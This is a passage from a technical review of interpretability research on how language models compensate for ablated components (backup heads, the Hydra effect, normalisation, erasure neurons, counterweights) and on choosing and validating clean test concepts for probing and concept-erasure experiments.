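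In the intact model m is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to b is 1 − m = 0. The irrelevant head has the same activation, the same slope and the same lack of effect, so any score based on these three measurements is the same for both heads. Once the main heads are ablated, the output equals b. Ablating the backup then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

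Gong and colleagues' proof relies on an example of this kind. It applies to perfectly dormant backups, but the backups in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant. It also applies to scores built from those three measurements, including the standard scores, but does not rule out every way of spotting a backup in an intact model.

### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues scored each method's ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen head of another kind, with 0.5 being chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard method applied to the intact model was AtP*, which is gradient-based. It scored 0.665 in the paper's detailed results but 0.815 in its main table.

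Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the first ablation. Measuring each head's effect only after the name movers were ablated gave 0.758, because that ranking also includes heads that were already important in the intact model. Subtracting each head's intact-model score from its post-ablation score raised AtP* to 0.938, almost matching the new method.

The ranking works less well as a shortlist. Its top eight heads include only four of the eight known backups, and its top twenty include six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups that missed Wang and colleagues' threshold.

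Those eight labels also favour the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues found the heads by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list of five likely backups using only measurements of the intact model. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983, while ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.444.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any ablation of similar severity would bring out the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in effect on the margin, effect on the whole output and depth in the network. When they used these sets as the "main" heads, recovery of the backups fell to about 0.40, which is worse than chance. This is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

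A separate experiment shows that other heads' responses to the ablation affect the margin. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the eight known backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the top eight heads in the method's own ranking fixed instead lowered it by 0.90.

Some measurements of the intact model identify the backups nearly as well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence scored 0.96, though this requires knowing what a name mover does. These measurements are useful for picking candidates, but only an ablation can show that a candidate takes over.

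The results on other models are much weaker. No other model has a list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different task, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. In eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, they ablated the four heads most involved in the task along with ten more chosen by their method. In every model, this did more damage than ablating the same four with ten random heads, from 1.9 times as much in the smallest Pythia to 22 times in Qwen2.5-7B. But choosing the extra heads with AtP*, applied to the intact models, led to slightly more damage on average, 6.9 times the random level compared with 6.7 for their method. The test also can't distinguish backups from heads that were important from the start.

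They also compared the ranking with how much each head contributed to self-repair after four groups of heads in GPT-2 small were ablated. The two agreed in 11 of 12 tests, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

### Looking for a second circuit

The same question applies to a whole circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, each enough for the task. Either one alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, so it looks like a full explanation. Chen and Yang (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and point out that standard search methods often detect only part of it.

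Wang and colleagues test whether the circuit is complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two margins. In the example, removing the first circuit leaves nothing in the explanation, but the model still does the task. Their 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the set that would make the two margins differ most, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The circuit for this very simple task is therefore still incomplete, even with eight backup heads.

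Other concepts may have no such backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In each of four models, the researchers removed the circuit they had found for animacy and ran the same search on what was left. They found almost nothing that could perform the same function, though they note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many components. Removing a whole circuit may also disable a backup that depends on its early steps. In the names task, for example, the backup heads could not select the right name to copy without the duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads.

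Narrowing a concept reduces entanglement, but it doesn't guarantee that a model has only one way to use the concept. A name drawn at random from a list surely has fewer associations than animacy, yet the name is the one with known backups. An experimenter has to test for backups separately, by ablating the main components and searching the remaining model again.

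## Factual recall and ordinary text: how models compensate for ablation

Backup heads are only one reason an ablation can do less damage than expected. In factual recall and ordinary text, some of the compensation comes from later components that normally lower the right answer's score but lower it less after the ablation. Some also comes from the rescaling of the model's activations just before it makes a prediction.

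### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the next word should be "baseball". For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the score of the model's top prediction with the total effect of ablating it. They then recalculated the direct effects of all later layers to see which had changed.

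In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top prediction's score, lowered it less after the ablation.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating an attention layer that directly adds 1 to the score would therefore lower the score by only about 0.3. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how regular the compensation was, not how much of the score it restored. Almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from MLP layers.

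DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which is further evidence that dropout isn't the general cause of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor models that still work without it, but they did not test this.

They also describe two toy networks that can't be distinguished by ablation. In both, an early component outputs 1 and a later component adds a value to that output. In the first network, the later component always adds the negative of what it receives, so the final output is 0 whether or not the early component is ablated. In the second, the later component adds nothing while the early component works and adds 1 when it fails, so the final output is always 1. Ablating the early component changes neither network's final output, even though only the second has a backup.

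### Measuring repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text and ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers. For the Pythia models, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the models' own training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

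When a head's output is replaced with its output on unrelated text, the replacement usually adds almost nothing to the right token's score, so a direct effect of 0.5 changes by about −0.5. If the score falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the score rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, which is more than the head originally contributed. If the score falls by 0.8, the formula gives −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this last case downstream breakage because later components do worse without the head.

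Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, in models of several families and sizes, but the effect was very noisy. The direct effect of some heads in Pythia-410M on a token's score barely predicted how much ablating them would change that score. Ablating a head that supported the right token sometimes raised that token's score. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

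### Normalisation

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP layer comes after them. Only normalisation is left to compensate for the ablation. Before a model turns its activations into scores, it divides them by a number S proportional to their overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the activations smaller, because components that support the same token tend to push in similar directions. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains.

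For a head in the last layer, the right token's score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce almost all the repair in the earlier example. However, the rescaling helps the prediction less than the score, because it adds 0.3 to the right token's score but also adds 0.2 to that of a rival token with a score of 10. The right token's lead therefore grows by only 0.1.

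Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They measured this only on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and capped the share for each token between 0% and 100% because the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. With the cap, a head would score 30% whether normalisation restored 30% on every token or overcompensated on three tokens in ten and did nothing on the rest. Elsewhere they describe 30% as normalisation's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They call the figure a rough indication that normalisation matters.

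### Erasure neurons

The late MLP layers in Chinchilla partly cancelled what earlier layers had written. Rushing and Nanda traced this behaviour to individual neurons, which they call erasure neurons. Like the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, these neurons produce self-repair because they lower the correct token's score less after an ablation, not because they take over the ablated head's function.

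In one experiment on Pythia-160M, researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and examined the tokens on which that layer compensated most for the loss. The neuron that compensated most usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

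The neurons that compensate most for an ablation vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also shifted by small amounts that largely cancelled out. An experimenter who adds up only the effects of the most helpful neurons can therefore overestimate how much the layer compensates.

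Components often oppose each other even when nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's contribution. When they scaled a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B to between zero and twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion. They didn't find this layer-to-layer correction in GPT-2, so it can't explain the repair that Wang and colleagues discovered there, although individual heads in GPT-2 do oppose each other.

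### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, later units (neurons, or directions along which a head or MLP layer writes) already respond to the signal in the intact model, usually by opposing it, and ablating the signal removes that opposition.

Experimenters asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the answer. Replacing these core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

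An ordinary ablation tests only one replacement value, so it can't show whether a later unit suddenly switches on or responds in proportion to the missing signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the core's activation in steps. They call the size of each change a dose, defined as

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter sets, and m is the midpoint between the neuron's normal activations on the two statements. Δ is the neuron's activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the statement under test. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then m is 3 and, for the true statement, Δ is −4. Leaving the activation at 5 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 3 gives 0, which removes the difference between true and false, and setting it to 1 gives −1, which reverses the difference.

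The contribution of a later unit to the margin then follows

E(λ) = own + γλ

The experimenters measure E at a given dose by replacing the unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement and recording how much the margin shrinks. The constant "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, and γ is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

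For neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. The neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at dose 0, and by almost nothing at dose −1. Removing the core's signal therefore seems to produce about 0.4 of repair, although the neuron still lowers the margin at dose 0.

Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers had chosen units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other units. After fitting each line to three doses, they predicted each unit's contribution at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of its range. A sudden switch would instead have produced a flat line followed by a jump. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off.

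A slope can be reliable even when the line fits the data poorly. For one of the 68 units, the line explained only 7% of the variation. But the slopes seem to reflect something built into the models, because the researchers could partly predict their size from the weights alone. Units whose input weights more closely matched the direction along which the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

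Ahmad and colleagues also tested name prediction in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup behaviour in that circuit is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model.

However, a negative slope does not always mean that a unit opposes the right answer in the intact model. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral-7B has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It adds almost nothing to the margin at dose 1 and 0.095 at dose 0, as a dormant backup would. A straight line fits equally well whether a backup gradually takes over or opposition gradually weakens. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components may have no coupling in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

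### Thirty per cent or 4.5 per cent

Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30%, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect, so the results may not conflict.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The Pile | Paired true and false statements |
| Edit | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move one or two neurons towards, and past, their values on the partner statement |
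| Outcome | Score of the right token | Margin between "true" and "false" |
| Normalisation's share | About 30% of the head's direct effect, capped for each token | At most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution |

The type of edit probably matters most. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the activations, but swapping one value for another doesn't necessarily do so. At large doses, the activations on true statements in Gemma and Qwen grew, so normalisation reduced each later unit's contribution.

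The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen that lowered the margin by 2.86 in the intact model. At a dose of −7, far outside the normal range, its contribution had risen by 6.94. Normalisation was multiplying contributions by 0.89, which could account for (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86) = 0.315 of that rise, or 4.5%. Between doses of 1 and −1, normalisation could account for at most 0.6% of the change. The researchers measured this on only one neuron in each of three models. They say their result doesn't contradict the earlier one, and they recommend holding normalisation fixed whenever an experiment deletes an output.

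Gong and colleagues did this when they searched for backup heads in GPT-2 small. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so normalisation does not explain most of that growth.

### Larger models repair less

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair on the name-prediction task in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed or weakened the heads that copy the right name until those heads had lost roughly 0.8 of their direct contribution to the margin between the two names. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

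| Parameters | Lost direct contribution | Fall in the margin | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

In the three smaller models, the margin was slightly higher after the ablation than before. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the copying heads don't matter. In the three larger models, between half and two thirds of the loss reached the output.

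Gupta and colleagues divide the repair into three parts: weaker suppression of the right name, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to a total repair of 0.97. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 and the other components contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for normalisation.

Much of the difference between small and large models comes from suppression. Copy-suppressing heads lower the margin by about 1.1 in the intact 410-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so the larger model has less suppression to release. The researchers suggest that smaller models overshoot in their middle layers and later heads correct the excess. The margin does rise above its final value before falling in the four smaller models, while in the two largest it peaks at the last layer.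 The overshoot and the suppression also broadly rose and fell together during training, but the researchers didn't intervene to test the explanation.

The largest model still has useful backups. When the researchers held 34 responding heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.30. Yet the changes in all the remaining attention heads' direct contributions added up to only 0.07, perhaps because some of them offset each other. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response.

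The trend also appeared when the researchers damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. These results all come from one task with fixed sentence templates. The Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the lost score in factual recall, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored 32% in the names task, but those experiments also differed in the model, the components and the measure.

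### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The explanations of self-repair have different implications for whether to use zero, mean or resample ablation. Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input.

Replacing a head's output with zero usually disturbs normalisation most because it changes the size of the activations most. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, zeroing the output could raise the correct token's score even when the head had supported that token. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or hold normalisation fixed. But the difference varies by head, and for one head in GPT-2 small, all three replacements affected the scale similarly.

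None of the three replacements avoids the problem of erasure neurons or backup heads, because each one removes the signal those components respond to.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, the three methods differ simply in how much they change the activation. In the earlier example, the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The table uses an assumed average of 2.5 over the whole dataset. The middle column gives Rushing and Nanda's results for a different head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest.

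| Replacement | Tokens on which normalisation enlarged the remaining activations | Dose for the true statement / false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | −1.5 / 1.5 |
| Average | 98.8% | −0.25 / 0.25 |
| Output on another input | 90.7% | Near 1 or −1, depending on the input |

Zero ablation therefore more than reverses the signal for the true statement and strengthens it for the false one. An experimenter who tested only true statements could draw the opposite conclusion from one who tested only false statements.

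Mean ablation comes close to removing the signal when the two classes are equally common, but only on average. If another pair of statements gives activations of 3.2 and 2.8, replacing both with 2.5 produces doses of −2.5 and 2.5, because the formula divides by the small difference between the two activations. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data.

When resample ablation draws replacements from the same task, its effect depends largely on chance. If the original statement is true, a replacement from another true statement leaves the signal roughly unchanged, while one from a false statement reverses it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this variation explains some of the noise in earlier studies. This is plausible, but ordinary text has no matched pairs, so the doses that Rushing and Nanda's heads received can't be calculated from them.

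The value that replaces a removed component's output also affects which components seem necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needs more components to perform well when the removed ones output zero than when they output an average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with averages for this reason.

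### Repair and the choice of concept

None of these experiments compared how much a model compensates for two different concepts while keeping the model, the components and the type of ablation the same. Some evidence suggests that compensation depends on what the ablated component was doing. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations with edits of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block had computed, and found that compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the edit. Gong and colleagues' comparison of the name movers with other sets of three heads in GPT-2 small also suggests this.

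Rushing and Nanda also remark that models don't seem to self-repair after the ablation of two common types of head, those that attend to the previous token and those that continue a repeated sequence. They describe this observation as anecdotal and suggest that models may always need these functions.

Patrawala and colleagues' results give a reason to expect the amount of repair after ablation to differ between concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer cancelled some directions in the previous layer's contribution almost completely and strengthened others by about half. Opposition between neighbouring layers also varied with the token, occurring at an average of 12.4 layers for a line break and 7.6 for "sustainability". If the next layer cancels one concept's direction but not another's, ablating the two concepts should lead to different amounts of repair. Patrawala and colleagues did not identify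 which concepts the directions represent, so this remains a guess.

Models compensate for ablation in the narrow task of judging statements true or false, as they do in name prediction. Normalisation depends on the size of the activations rather than on what a direction means, so it can hide part of the damage from ablating any concept unless the experimenter holds the normalisation fixed.

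## How to choose a test concept and check that it is clean

Apart from normalisation, the problems that mislead ablation experiments vary considerably between concepts. In the table below, the directions column gives the maximum number of directions that linear guarding can require on the data used to fit the eraser, which is one fewer than the number of values the concept has. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described so far settles the question. The last column is a judgement about how clearly the task determines the right answer.

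| Concept | Values | Labels | Associated information | Directions | Nonlinear remainder | Backups | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | Clear for "sister", debatable for names | Professions, stereotypes, appearance | 1 | Large | Untested | Fair: "nurse" has no correct pronoun |
| Part of speech | 12 to 45 | Standard tags, with some errors | Word identity, tense | 11 to 44 | Likely | Later layers restore erased tags | Poor: almost any prediction may change |
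| Sentence structure | Many | Depend on a theory of grammar | Word order, distance between words | Untested | Untested | Possible | Good for "was" or "were", weaker for questions |
| Verb number | 2 | Nearly exact | Little | 1 | Possible | Possible | Very good |
| First letter | 26 | Exact | Word identity | 25 | Untested | Untested | Good, but only in spelling prompts |
| Name prediction | 100 names | Exact | Very little | 99 | Untested | Eight known heads | Very good |
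| Factual recall | Many | Exact for well-known facts | A great deal | Untested | Untested | Later attention layers | Good |

No concept does well in every column, though verb number comes closest. The number of directions a concept needs is a poor guide to how clean it is, since gender needs only one and the first letter may need 25.

### What makes a concept suitable

A good test concept has few downstream uses. Each extra use gives an edit another way to change the output, which makes the result harder to predict and interpret.

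The test concept's labels should be exact. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect probe scores about 95%, and an experimenter can't tell a real failure from a mislabelled example.

The test concept should also allow minimal pairs, so that an experimenter can swap one activation for another and know what should change. Kumar and colleagues suggest using such pairs instead of removing concepts with probes, because everything correlated with the concept stays the same within a pair. They warn that the pairs have to cover all the ways the concept can appear in a text.

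Before making an edit, the experimenter should write down which predictions should change and which should stay the same. The predictions that should stay the same are easy to neglect, but a test that measures only change cannot distinguish a successful edit from one that broke the model.

Finally, the concept's labels should be uncorrelated with other properties of the text. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect number words such as "fifteen" without using sentence length, then used INLP to remove sentence length from the activations. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, although removing only sentence length would not have affected it. Accuracy fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated in INLP's training data.

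The same thing happened with real text. In one dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of words such as "never". The classifier had ignored those words, but INLP still reduced it to guessing unless the words were uncorrelated with the label.

Stopping INLP early did not help. The classifier ignored sentence length before the removal. When length and number words agreed 80% of the time, running INLP only until accuracy first dropped made the classifier start using length, and changing the length then moved its predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points.

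Kumar and colleagues propose a score for detecting this problem in a probe. It compares accuracy on the examples that break the correlation, A, with the accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples, A*:

spuriousness = |1 − A/A*|

Suppose most nouns in a dataset come early in the sentence and most verbs come late. A noun-or-verb probe gets 72% of the late nouns and early verbs right. A second probe, trained only on early words so that it can't use position, gets 96% of those same late nouns and early verbs right. The score is 1 − 72/96 = 0.25, so the first probe relies partly on position.

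Balanced labels are not enough, because the model may mix two independent properties. If it stores only their sum, in a single coordinate, no eraser can remove one and keep the other. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes an eraser that guards a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label. Its edit is the same as LEACE's only if the directions for the two properties are at right angles after whitening. Equivalently, the best linear predictions of the two properties must be uncorrelated, which an experimenter can check with two regressions.

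### Checking the probe and the edit

The easiest check, done before any edit, is to test whether the probe has learned the concept from the activations or only memorised its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

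They tested this on ELMo, a language model older than BERT. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real tags reveals much less about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2% and lowered it to 80.6% on the random ones. (The paper's name for the gap between the two accuracies is selectivity, which has nothing to do with the selectivity score that Canby and colleagues use for edits.)

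Comparing layers by the gap can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the real tags in ELMo's first layer than in its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger in the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) fairly objects that testing a probe on random labels assumes the activations don't contain those labels, when they do contain the word's identity, which determines the label. The paper's probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned very little by itself.

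Random labels make a better control when they are tied to the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control.

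The next check compares the edit with random edits that delete the same number of dimensions. The size of the edit can greatly affect this comparison. In *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a small transformer trained to count open brackets lost 93% of its above-chance accuracy when INLP deleted 100 of its 128 dimensions, but it also lost 59% when 100 random dimensions were deleted. With only 32 dimensions deleted, it lost 83% with INLP and 4% with random deletion, which is much better evidence that the model needs the targeted directions.

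Random directions should also match the targeted ones in how much the activations vary along them. In one model, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction had almost no effect, but that result did not show whether the model used the concept.

An even stricter control matches the targeted edit's effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measure how far an edit shifts a model's next-word probabilities on neutral Wikipedia sentences, and compare directions only at the same average shift. They do this for steering, which adds a direction to the activations. For a deletion, an experimenter could delete more random directions in the control until it shifts predictions on neutral text as much as the targeted deletion does.

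After the edit, the experimenter should train a new probe on the edited activations. Jiang did this with models that track parity, meaning whether a string of digits has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. In one model, the original probe was 98.7% accurate, and after Jiang deleted its direction, a new probe reached 98.8%. Jiang concludes that deleting a single direction can't show whether a model needs a concept, and recommends INLP.

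That conclusion is too strong, because deleting the difference of means would be enough to guard parity on the data in hand. INLP removed between 66 and 100 directions on average, depending on the model. The advice to retrain the probe is sound, but the eraser should be mean projection or LEACE. The experimenter should then also train a small nonlinear probe and test both probes on new text.

The probe and the edit also have to use the same point in the network. Jiang notes that a common way of extracting Pythia's activations returns the last layer's values after the final normalisation, but an edit to that layer's output happens before that normalisation.

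Completeness and selectivity then measure how well the edit worked. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes on sentences in which the subject's number and the nearby noun's number were independent, so that neither probe could rely on the other property. In BERT's last layer, INLP scored only 0.33 for completeness, even though the linear method that switches the subject's number scored 1.00 with the same classifiers.

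Unlike a retrained probe, those validation probes were trained only on unedited activations. Suppose singular subjects lie at 1 on some coordinate and plural ones at 5. Setting the coordinate to zero makes all the subjects identical, so no retrained probe can tell them apart. But the validation probe classifies them all as singular. If it does so with 99% confidence, completeness is 0.02 instead of 1. Canby and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the low scores for removal, since no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. An experimenter needs both the validation probe and a retrained one, because a low completeness score alone doesn't prove that information remains.

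Collateral damage needs to be tested on the frozen model. Holsteg and colleagues prove that an ordinary linear classifier retrained after erasure makes the same predictions whichever eraser was used, as long as the erasers delete the same directions. Retraining can therefore hide differences in damage that would matter to the model's later layers, which stay fixed.

The search for backups comes last because it takes the most work. An experimenter can use conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues tried on the name movers, and hold normalisation fixed.

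### A noun-or-verb test

"Walk" is a suitable test word because it means nearly the same thing as a noun and as a verb. Linguists call this zero-derivation, and *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)* (2024) tests five language models on it. "Drink", "wash", "drive" and "paint" would also work. "Lead", suggested by a commenter on Roger's post about GPT-2, *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, is a poor choice because the metal and the verb differ in meaning and sound as well as part of speech.

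The word before "walk" shows whether it is a noun or a verb, so a probe trained on "the walk" and "to walk" might only detect "the" and "to". *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* (2013) relied on this kind of cue to interpret questions typed into a help system, where neighbouring function words determine whether "print" is a noun or a verb.

One remedy is to use several cue words and keep some of them out of training. Every sentence could begin "They said", followed by a cue and an ambiguous word. "The", "a" and "our" make the word a noun, and "to", "we" and "you" make it a verb. Each ambiguous word appears equally often with all six cues, so the word alone doesn't predict the label. The experimenter trains the probe on activations at the ambiguous word, using sentences with two noun cues and two verb cues, then tests it on sentences with the remaining noun cue and verb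 cue. There are nine ways to choose the pair to leave out.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses the term "strong decodability" to mean that the same probe keeps working, without retraining, when the experimenter changes the input. Some of the ambiguous words should also stay out of training.

The six cues also provide a control task. There are ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, and only one matches the grammar. A probe that recognises individual cue words can learn all ten divisions equally well on the cues it was trained on. When tested on cues left out of training, a probe should succeed only on the grammatical division.

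Even then, the probe might be detecting the class of the preceding word, since "the", "a" and "our" are all determiners. Phrases such as "the drive and walk" and "to drive and walk" help because the two words before "walk" are the same in both. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) uses a similar contrast between "this pants suit", where "suit" is a noun, and "these pants suit me", where it is a verb. That pair is also flawed, because "this" and "these" differ in number and "suit" changes its meaning.

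For the behavioural test, the experimenter needs next words that each fit only one category. For example, "was" can follow the noun in "They said the walk", and "it" can follow the verb in "They said to walk". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "was" to that of "it". If the score averages 4 after noun cues and −4 after verb cues, erasing the category should bring the two averages together, and swapping the part of the activation along the category's direction between noun and verb prompts should roughly exchange them.

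Other predictions should stay the same. "Home" fits after both "the walk" and "to walk", so it should remain much more likely after "walk" than after "drink". "Was" should remain more likely than "were" after "the walk"; otherwise, the edit has damaged grammatical number. Predictions on sentences without any ambiguous word should hardly change.

The edit belongs in a middle layer. Linear guarding makes the average activation the same for nouns and verbs, and in the last layer the model computes its scores almost linearly from the activations. An edit there would make the average scores nearly equal whether or not the model had used the category in any earlier layer, so the test couldn't show whether it had.

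| Result that counts against cleanness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe fails on cues left out of training | It reads the cue words and not the category |
| A new linear probe is at chance but a nonlinear one is not | Some of the category is stored nonlinearly |
| Probes on later layers can read the category again | Later layers rebuild it from the cue |
| "Home" is no longer more likely after "walk" than after "drink" | The category is entangled with the word's identity |
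| Joint ablation does much more damage than the separate effects added up | The model has backup components |
| The score moves after "the" but not after "to" | The model treats one category as the default |

The third result is quite likely, because attention heads in later layers can still attend to "the" or "to". Blocking attention to the cue after the edited layer would show whether they do. It would also remove other information about the cue, so the unedited model needs the same block for comparison.

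### Spelling and constructed languages

British and American spellings are easy to label exactly and to pair, as with "colour" and "color". An experimenter could begin a text with one of these and measure whether the model later assigns a higher probability to "honour" or "honor". Its predictions for words spelled the same in both countries should not change. But spelling correlates with vocabulary, place names and topics. If erasing the spelling direction also changes the relative probabilities of "lorry" and "truck", the direction represents dialect in general, which is a much broader concept than spelling.

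A constructed language avoids such associations because the experimenter writes its rules. In *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, Conti and Wisniewski (2023) generated sentences that follow French gender rules but ignore meaning, to keep stereotypes out. They trained small language models on 10,000 of these sentences, then trained probes to read each noun's gender. No noun in a probe's training data appeared in its test data.

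| Did the model's training text reveal the noun's gender? | Does the test sentence reveal it? | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50.4% |
| No | Yes | 95.8% |
| Yes | No | 99.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.99% |

The first row is especially useful for testing a method, because with natural text the experimenter can almost never know that the information is absent. The last row provides two known sources of the same information, so an experimenter could cut off one and see whether an ablation method correctly detects that the other remains.

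Clean data don't guarantee a simple model, however. Even with perfectly balanced training text, some models predicted masculine more often and others feminine when the input gave no evidence of gender, and the amount of bias varied widely among twenty models. An experimenter should therefore train several models. Conti and Wisniewski also caution that their results show only what can happen in a language model and don't establish what happens in large ones trained on natural text.

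### Whether results carry over to concepts people care about

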